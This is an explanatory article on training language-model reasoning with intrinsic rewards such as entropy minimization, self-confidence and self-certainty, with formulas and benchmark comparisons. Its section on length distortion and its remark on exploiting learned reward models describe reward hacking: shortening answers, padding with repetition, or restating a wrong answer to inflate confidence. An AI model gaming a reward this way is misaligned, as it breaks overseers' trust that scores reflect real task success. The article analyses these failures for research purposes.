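# Entropy, confidence and agreement as rewards for language-model reasoning

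## How a model can be trained to reason without an answer key

A large language model can learn to reason by trial and error. It writes many solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score usually comes from comparing the final answer with an answer key. Since 2025, a growing number of methods have worked without a key. They compute the score from the model itself, rewarding low entropy, high confidence, or reaching the same answer on repeated attempts.

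### How a model produces a response

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the text so far ends with "the answer is". In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the model might give probability 0.7 to "408" and 0.1 each to "398", "418" and "388". The software would then have a 70% chance of drawing the correct answer, 408.

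A *response* (called a *rollout* in many papers) is one complete text that the model samples for a problem, including its reasoning and final answer. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *policy*, written π, is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and training changes this distribution.

Two quantities describe how such distributions look. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

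$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

For the four tokens above, with natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94. Four equally likely tokens would give 1.39, the maximum, and a single token with all the probability would give zero. *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is 0.43 from the uniform distribution (0.25 on each token) to the model's distribution, and 0.45 in the other direction. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

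### How rewards change the policy

Models first acquire their probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write pretraining and reinforcement learning in the same form, which makes the difference easy to see. Pretraining pushes up the probability of every token in the training text with equal weight, good or bad. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own text and weights the push by a reward *r*. For a problem *x* and a response *y*, the direction in which to move the model's parameters θ is

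$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The training algorithm samples responses from the model and shifts the model's parameters to make each response more probable in proportion to its reward. The formula uses the reward only as a number, so the reward can come from a human grader, a test suite, or a calculation on the model's own probabilities.

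The usual algorithm in this field is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network with the average reward of a group of responses to the same problem.

1. Sample a group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 16, with 32 problems in each training step.
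2. Score each response. Say that 4 of the 16 end in the right answer and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0.
3. Subtract the group mean, here 0.25. Correct responses now stand at 0.75 and incorrect ones at −0.25.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43. The results, +1.73 and −0.58, are the *advantages*.
5. Update the policy. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the tokens in that response, and a negative one pushes it down.

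As a formula, the advantage of response *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO keeps the update small in two ways. It clips the objective, so changing a token's probability brings no further gain once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a set limit. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and a reference copy of the model.

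When all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A score computed without an answer key therefore gives no signal if it is higher on easy problems than on hard ones but equal across the responses to each problem. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. When confidence is the reward, GRPO turns a difference of a thousandth between two responses into one as large as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a faulty step in a response that earns a high reward is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it.

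### Verified rewards, and why keys run short

A *verified reward* comes from checking the final answer with an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such rewards. Its models received 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and none otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions whose constraints a program could check. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

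*DeepSeek-R1* soon reported much larger gains. Its first model learned only from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, with no human-written solutions at this stage. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Verified rewards are appealing partly because a model cannot easily game them. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models (networks that imitate human judgments of quality) for its reasoning tasks, because the model being trained finds ways to exploit them in long training runs. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an incorrect response can still pass the check used for a verified reward, for instance when a test suite is weak.

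In mathematics, the equivalent is a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. A model trained with RLVR had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 23 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME 2024. These samples are tiny and come from the hardest problems, where lucky guesses are most likely. Still, they show that even a verified reward is direct evidence only of a correct answer, and indirect evidence of sound reasoning.

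The bigger difficulty is getting enough answer keys. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every new problem needs its own answer or tests, and in expert fields these are expensive to write. Many tasks can't have a key at all. An essay or an open question can have several good answers, and which is best depends on the context. For writing tasks where no reliable reward was available, *DeepSeek-R1* used human annotation and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

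Some problems are also too hard for human graders. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that reliable keys become harder to obtain as models match or pass human experts in specialized fields. This argument is weaker where a proof checker exists, since the checker can verify a formal proof even if few people could have written it. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, as Yang and colleagues note, and most subjects have no such checker.

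### Measuring success

Whatever the reward, researchers judge the trained model on problems that do have keys. They use three measures, and the three can disagree.

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single response is correct, in other words average accuracy. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it: sample *n* responses, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

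$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 50 of 200 responses are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. *Majority accuracy* measures whether the most common final answer among several responses is correct.

If a model gives the right answer to a problem 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, ten attempts will very probably include a correct one, but a vote over many attempts will nearly always pick the wrong answer. If the wrong answers were scattered instead, the right answer could win with the same 25%. In *DeepSeek-R1*, majority voting raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%.

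Training can also move the measures in opposite directions. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR and found that pass@1 rose while pass@k at large *k* fell. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@128 fell by about 9 points. So we can't tell from a gain in pass@1 alone whether a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Rewards from the model itself

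An *intrinsic reward* needs no answer key because it uses only the model's own probabilities or samples. Other names for this approach are internal feedback and unsupervised RLVR. He et al. sort the methods into two families. *Certainty rewards* score a single response by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. *Agreement rewards* compare several responses to the same problem and favour those whose answers match the others. Either kind of score can replace the verified reward in step 2 of GRPO without changing the rest of the algorithm.

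Both families assume that a model is more confident when it is right, but the definitions don't guarantee this. If "408" and "398" were swapped in the multiplication example, the wrong answer would have probability 0.7 and the entropy would still be 0.94. A vote would favor the wrong answer just as strongly. According to Yang and colleagues, entropy works as a reward only if the starting model already gives good solutions a useful share of the probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems at hand.

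Early evidence showed that a model's confidence can help identify correct answers. Chen and colleagues tested a code-writing model on 164 programming problems. A single sample solved 37.7% of them. When they drew 100 samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. At least one of the 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of the problems, so selecting by confidence achieved about a sixth of the improvement possible with a perfect selector. In a similar comparison, ranking samples by the *sum* of their log-probabilities instead of the average did slightly worse than picking at random. This may be because each extra token lowers the sum, which penalizes longer samples.

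That experiment used confidence to choose among finished responses. Training on confidence is more demanding, because each update changes the probabilities used to compute the next reward. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a wider shift from using uncertainty to diagnose finished outputs to using it to steer models, including as a reward. They also warn that a confidence score can match average accuracy well and still fail to separate right from wrong responses to a single question. GRPO depends on that separation because it compares only responses to the same question.

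The idea of training a model towards its own confident predictions is older than language models. He et al. trace it to work on classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers had few labelled examples but many unlabelled ones. They assumed that the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples, so a good classifier should rarely be uncertain which class an example belongs to. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio turned this assumption into a training objective, entropy minimization, which penalizes spread-out predictions on unlabelled examples. Pseudo-labelling, which Lee proposed in 2013, trains the classifier on its own most probable class as if that were the true label. Later work on test-time adaptation minimized entropy on the new images a trained classifier received in use. Certainty rewards derive from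 entropy minimization, and a majority vote over a language model's responses is in effect a pseudo-label.

The analogy is imperfect because entropy minimization and pseudo-labelling began as additions to training on some true labels, which constrained the classifier, whereas reinforcement learning on a purely intrinsic reward is constrained only by what the model learned earlier. Unlike a classifier, which cannot change the image it is given, a language model also writes the text on which its confidence is measured. It can therefore raise its reward either by solving problems more reliably or just by writing more predictable text.

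Two questions remain about using entropy, confidence or agreement as a reward. One is how hundreds of training steps on such a signal affect a model's accuracy. The other is whether the signal tracks correct answers, or sound reasoning, to begin with. The questions need separate answers because a score that picks out good responses before training may stop doing so once the model has learned to maximize it.

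## Rewarding low entropy and high probability

The simplest certainty rewards use a standard measure of confidence as *r*. Several groups published methods of this kind in May and June 2025. One method sums a score over the tokens of a response, another averages it, and a third multiplies the probabilities. This choice determines what kind of text earns a high reward.

### Entropy of a token and entropy of a response

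Entropy applies to the distribution over complete responses just as it does to a single next-token distribution, except that the sum now runs over every text the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum term by term, because there are far too many texts. But each term is log π(y|x) weighted by the chance of sampling *y*, so the sum is an expected value:

$$H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

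If a training program samples responses from a model and rewards each with its own log-probability, the expected reward is minus the entropy of the model's distribution over complete responses, so raising the reward lowers the entropy. Suppose the four possible answers to 17 × 24 are complete responses. "408" has probability 0.7 and log-probability −0.36, and each of the three wrong answers has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.30. The expected reward is 0.7 × (−0.36) + 0.3 × (−2.30) = −0.94, and the entropy is 0.94.

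The log-probability of a longer response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. At each position, the expected log-probability of the next token is minus the entropy of the next-token distribution, by the same argument as before. Adding up over positions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

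The log-probability of a response and minus its total token entropy are equal on average, but they can score individual responses very differently. In the one-token example, the log-probability reward gives "408" −0.36 and "398" −2.30, so training favours "408". The token-entropy reward gives both −0.94, because the entropy at that position does not depend on which token is sampled, so every advantage is zero. Token entropy can separate two responses only after they diverge, when one continuation may be easier for the model to predict than the other.

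Averaging the token entropies rather than summing them changes the objective. Suppose one policy writes 10 tokens with an entropy of 0.5 each and another writes 30 tokens with an entropy of 0.2 each. The second policy has a much lower average but a higher total, 6 against 5, so its complete responses are harder to predict. A model can therefore lower its average token entropy without concentrating its probability on fewer responses.

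### Entropy minimization in three forms

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much minimizing entropy alone, without labels, could improve a language model's reasoning. They minimized it during fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and inference.

*EM-FT*, the fine-tuning version, samples responses from the model, holds the text fixed, and adjusts the parameters so that the next-token distributions along that text become more peaked. Its loss for *N* sampled responses is

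$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EM-FT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^i|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^i_{<t})\big)$$

EM-FT involves no reward and no comparison between responses. *EM-RL* uses the policy gradient, with one of two rewards:

$$r_{\text{seq}}(y) = \sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \qquad\quad r_{\text{tok}}(y) = -\sum_{t} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The algorithm takes each response's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. This baseline comes from RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which is closely related to GRPO. A weak KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model.

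EM-FT and the token version of EM-RL (EM-RL-token) both lower the expected total entropy, but in different ways. This total depends on which texts the model tends to write and on how spread out its next-token distributions are along those texts. EM-RL-token shifts probability towards texts with low entropy, while EM-FT treats the texts as fixed and makes the next-token distributions along them less spread out.

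Agarwal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models: Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems, and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 coding problems. In the reinforcement learning runs, they sampled four responses per problem. The comparison runs with GRPO and RLOO used the same problems, but with answers and test suites. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

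| Training | Answer key or tests | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token scored within a point of RLOO in mathematics and within half a point in coding. Agarwal and colleagues had expected the sequence reward to suit short problems with a few acceptable solutions, and the token reward to suit long chains of reasoning, where the model might go wrong partway through. On average, the token reward did a little better in both subjects. EM-FT used about a thirteenth of the computation of the reinforcement learning runs and achieved most of the gain in mathematics. In coding, it raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other.

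Some of these differences are very small in absolute terms. Of the 90 AIME problems in this experiment, the starting model solved about 14, EM-RL-token 17 and RLOO 21. All the reinforcement learning runs also used early stopping based on validation results, so the scores come from a favourable point in each run and give little idea of how the models would have performed after longer training. If the validation set had an answer key, the procedure as a whole wasn't quite free of labels.

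The same training did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta. Its average across the five mathematics benchmarks was 19.6% before training, 19.9% after EM-RL-token, and 25.6% after RLOO with an answer key. On one benchmark of undergraduate science problems, all three entropy methods that Agarwal and colleagues tried made the model worse. They also tested a task where the model predicts how a particular person would react to a new situation, given statements about that person's values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% on this task before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after it.

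Agarwal and colleagues explain these failures by saying that the method needs a capable starting model whose confidence correlates with correctness. Yang and colleagues name the same two conditions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacked some of the reasoning habits that Qwen had acquired before this training, which would make Llama's confidence a less reliable sign of correctness. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

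### Lowering entropy without training

*EM-INF* leaves the model's parameters alone. Before each token, the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. EM-INF treats the logits **z** as free variables and takes 5 to 15 gradient steps on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EM-INF}} = \max\Big(H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{z})\big),\ \delta\Big)$$

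The floor δ, between 0.1 and 0.5, stops the process before one token takes all the probability. A single step of size η changes the logit of token *i* as follows:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

A token's logit rises if its probability exceeds e to the power −H, and falls if its probability is lower. In the multiplication example the threshold is 0.39, so the logit of "408" rises and those of the three wrong answers fall. Because the change is proportional to *p*, very rare tokens hardly move, and a plausible runner-up can drop below a token that was initially less likely. Lowering the sampling temperature, the ordinary way to make outputs more predictable, never reorders tokens. Neither method changes which token is most probable, so neither affects the output if the software always picks that token.

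The most striking result is on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks. EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on complete problems from 4.6% to 10.7%, compared with 9.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These percentages are consistent with a set of 65 problems, which would make the lead over GPT-4o a single problem. GPT-4o did much better on the smaller subproblems, scoring 35.4% to Qwen's 27.1%. In mathematics, adjusting the temperature to reach a target entropy gave a higher average than EM-INF for two of the three models tested. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sampling less randomly, and reordering tokens may matter mainly on problems where the model is very uncertain.

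### One problem and ten steps

If entropy minimization mostly brings out what a model can already do, it might need very little data. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on a single problem. Their loss is like that of EM-FT, except that they average the token entropies instead of summing them. After ten steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. Its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and coding matched that of the best model in their comparison, which was trained on 129,000 problems with verified rewards.

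However, Gao and colleagues repeated the training with 16 random seeds and found that average scores could differ by a factor of two between seeds with identical settings. They reported results at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which they preferred because scores vary more there and reach higher peaks. Picking a peak requires a benchmark with answers. Their method of choosing the training problem also requires answers, because they looked for a problem that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The example they print asks for a wind speed and lists 12.8 as the correct answer, although the exact value is about 12.7.

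After roughly the tenth step, average accuracy began to fall while the entropy loss continued to improve. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method reshapes the model's distribution and doesn't teach it anything. Results also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than a point, and a Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning with verified rewards dropped from 44.1% to 39.1%. Accuracy improved when reinforcement learning came after entropy minimization. A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, reports substantial gains for a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text with benchmark problems removed. This makes it less likely that the method only helps a model recall memorized answers.

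### RENT

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, short for reinforcement learning via entropy minimization. It plugs the average token entropy, with a minus sign, into GRPO:

$$r_{\text{RENT}}(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, two sets of American competition problems (AMC and AIME), and GPQA, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science. Every model scored higher on every benchmark after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, but only from 90.6% to 91.1% on GSM8K.

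Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved, from 49.6% to 54.8% on MATH500 and from 22.1% to 33.9% on AMC. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero effect that Agarwal and colleagues found on the same model. Averaging the entropies may have helped, but the evaluations also differed. Agarwal and colleagues measured the untrained Llama at 40.6% on MATH500, nine points lower. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise from 22.5% to 40.0% on GPQA probably includes some improvement in giving the answer in the expected form, because its starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

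Prabhudesai and colleagues also measured how well the entropy of different parts of a response correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME. The correlation was much stronger for the last part of the response than for the first. Their project page singles out the tokens of the final answer, but in the paper the entropy of those tokens alone correlated only weakly with accuracy. A plausible reason is that the preceding lines have usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the model is nearly certain of those few tokens whether the reasoning was good or bad.

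RENT also depends on confidence correlating with correctness. Prabhudesai and colleagues support this assumption with training curves on AMC and MATH500, in which accuracy and confidence rose together. The curves show that the assumption held for the models and problems tested, but Qwen models are strong on most of those problems.

### RLSC

Reinforcement learning via self-confidence, or RLSC, starts from voting. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, reasoned that training a model towards its most common answer makes repeated samples agree more often. They therefore tried to maximize agreement directly. The probability that two independently sampled responses are identical is

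$$F(\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same text. In the multiplication example it is 0.52. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta F = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the policy gradient with the probability of the response as the reward. EM-RL-sequence uses the logarithm of that probability as its reward.

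Voting compares only final answers, whereas *F* counts two solutions as agreeing only if their texts match token for token. Two correct solutions in different words therefore count as disagreement under *F*, and two long solutions to the same problem will almost never match.

In training, Li and colleagues used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_y \big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+\alpha\big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

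where the sum runs over the sampled responses, π_old is a frozen copy of the model, and α is zero or a small constant such as 0.1. They report that the constant improves convergence and generalization. It may do more than that. A response of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of about two ten-millionths. Next to α = 0.1 this is nothing, so a long response gets practically the same push however confident the model was in it, and the outcome depends mainly on which responses the model happened to sample. Li and colleagues left a full test of the smoothing constant to future work, so it isn't clear how much their results owe to the confidence reward.

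Li and colleagues trained on the AIME 2024 problems for 10 or 20 steps, with 16 responses per problem. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024 itself, or from four problems out of 30 to eight. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 27 points on MATH500 but fell by 3 on GPQA. Li and colleagues also took the trained models' shorter answers as a sign of more concise reasoning, though they didn't measure length. In one of their examples, the trained model's solution is marked correct but answers a different question from the one printed above it.

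They remark that the original Qwen model often did not work properly when evaluated directly. This matters for all the gains in this field, because a model that starts from an artificially low score can improve without reasoning any better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection to several papers. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, examined an experiment in which *raising* entropy improved a small Qwen model's MATH500 score by about 27%.

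### RLSF and the gap between the top two tokens

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF), from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measures confidence only on the *M* tokens of the final answer. The score is the average gap between the most probable token and the runner-up:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m^{(1)} - p_m^{(2)}\big)$$

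A frozen model writes ten responses per problem, the gap ranks them, and a separate reward model learns to reproduce the ranking. PPO then trains the policy on that reward model. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model improved from 54.5% to 61.1% on common-sense questions, and its average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 25.1 to 19.6 points. Google's Gemma 2, which was better calibrated initially, gained less than three points on GSM8K, and its calibration stayed about the same. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later used the gap over the whole response and reported that it correlated strongly with correct answers.

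### How length distorts the reward

Each of these formulas can reward a model for something other than solving the problem. RLSC multiplies token probabilities, which favors short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and a 50-token response has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005. The model is equally confident at every step in both, but the shorter response gets about 70 times the reward. Even a wild guess can score higher than careful work if it is short enough. Five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each multiply to 0.03, six times the score of the 50-token response.

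EM-RL-sequence takes the logarithm, which reduces the contrast to −1.05 against −5.27 but doesn't change the order. EM-RL-token has the same bias because it sums entropies, and an extra token can increase the sum but never reduce it. Comparing responses within a group doesn't remove the bias, because the shorter response still scores higher.

Dividing the total entropy by the response's length removes this penalty but lets the model raise its reward by padding. For example, a response might have ten tokens with an entropy of 0.8 each. If the model then adds ten tokens that repeat an earlier line, each might have an entropy of only 0.02 because the repetition is so predictable. The average falls from 0.8 to (10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.02) / 20 = 0.41, even though the solution hasn't changed. The total rises slightly, from 8.0 to 8.2, so a summed reward would have discouraged the padding.

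He et al. observed both failures in training. Multiplying probabilities led to overly short answers, and averaging entropies led to repetitive text. However, they averaged both EM-RL rewards over length, whereas Agarwal et al. defined them as sums, so the repetition is evidence about the averaged form. RENT's reward is similarly ambiguous, since the paper defines it as an average and the project page as a sum.

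Scoring only the answer tokens, as RLSF does, removes the direct effect of length on the reward. But any text that makes the answer easy to predict still raises the score, so stating a wrong answer and then repeating it on the next line is as effective as giving a proof.

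## Rewarding self-certainty

Self-certainty takes into account the tokens to which the model gives almost no probability, whereas the certainty rewards described so far depend almost entirely on the few tokens the model might plausibly write next. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed it in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* as a way to choose among finished responses. A few months later, a group that included some of the same researchers used it as a training reward in a method called Intuitor.

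### The formula

At each position, self-certainty is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution *U* to the model's next-token distribution *p*. The uniform distribution gives each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/*V*, so the definition of KL divergence becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p) = \sum_v \frac{1}{V}\log\frac{1/V}{p(v)} = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \log p(v)$$

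The self-certainty of a response is the average of this quantity over its tokens. In one table, He et al. add log *V* instead of subtracting it, although their derivation has the correct sign. The error doesn't affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any constant.

KL divergence in the other direction, from *p* to *U*, equals log *V* minus the entropy of *p*, so rewarding it would be the same as rewarding low entropy. The two directions weight the tokens differently. Entropy multiplies each log-probability by the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.0001 adds almost nothing. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, and the most unlikely tokens have by far the largest negative logarithms. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the two measures can rank distributions in opposite order:

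| Next-token distribution | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.6, 0.3998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.67 | 3.58 |

The first distribution is more confident as measured by entropy, because it puts most of its probability on a single token. Self-certainty is higher for the second, which splits most of its probability about evenly between two tokens but makes the other two a hundred times less likely.

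This effect is larger with a real vocabulary. Kang and colleagues print two responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a problem about the price of drinking glasses. The correct response has a self-certainty of 17.81 and the incorrect one 17.13. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so log *V* is 11.8 and the average log-probability in the correct response is about −29.6, which corresponds to a probability of one in seven trillion. Nearly all of the score therefore reflects how little probability the model gives to tokens it would never write.

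Self-certainty also has no upper limit. It keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely, whereas entropy can't fall below zero. Like token entropy, it ignores which token the model draws, so the second distribution scores 3.58 even if the model draws a token with probability 0.0001. A response can therefore have high self-certainty and still be very improbable, as He and colleagues point out.

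### Choosing among sampled answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes *N* responses to a problem and the one with the best score is selected. Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with other scores, including entropy and perplexity (which ranks responses in the same order as average log-probability). They used LiveBench-Math, a benchmark released after the Llama model they tested. Only self-certainty kept improving as *N* grew to 32 and 64, while the other scores levelled off or got worse after *N* = 16.

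Voting still worked better wherever answers could be compared. On the test set of MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH500 comes, the first usable answer was correct 49.1% of the time. Picking the most self-certain of 64 responses raised this to 56.7%, and a majority vote raised it to 63.4%. Kang and colleagues then combined the two by ranking the responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank *r* a weighted vote:

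$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

With *p* = 0 this is an ordinary vote, and a larger *p* gives confident responses more weight. The best value of *p* reached 64.1%, but several values were compared on the same problems, so some of the 0.7-point gain may come from picking the best one.

Kang and colleagues also tried averaging self-certainty over all responses with the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest average. Accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 responses to 32.9% with 64. An answer that appears only once can win on a single extreme score, and more samples mean more such answers. Reinforcement learning also samples many responses and favours the highest scores, so such outliers matter there too.

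Self-certainty is most useful for tasks like programming, where two correct solutions rarely have the same text, so a simple vote is impossible. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, it beat greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) for both models Kang and colleagues tested.

### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which they published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It is GRPO with the verified reward replaced by

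$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Unlike a reward of 0 or 1, self-certainty almost never ties, so Intuitor learns something from every problem, for better or worse.

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Training ran for 58 steps, about one pass through the data, with seven responses per problem. They also ran GRPO with an answer key under the same settings, then extended the comparison to other models, some of them larger. The table gives accuracy in per cent before training, after GRPO with the key, and after Intuitor, in that order. In CRUXEval-O, the model must give the output of short Python functions.

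| Starting model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 5.6 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 32.8 / 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6 | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3 |
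| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5 |

In mathematics, Intuitor scored within three points of GRPO with the answer key on every model. The 3B model made its whole gain in the first ten steps, reaching 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final 61.2% and 79.2%. GRPO was slower, at 59.6% on MATH500 after ten steps, but kept improving. The 1.5B model's jump from 9.0% to 53.0% is weak evidence of better reasoning, because before training the model mostly answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

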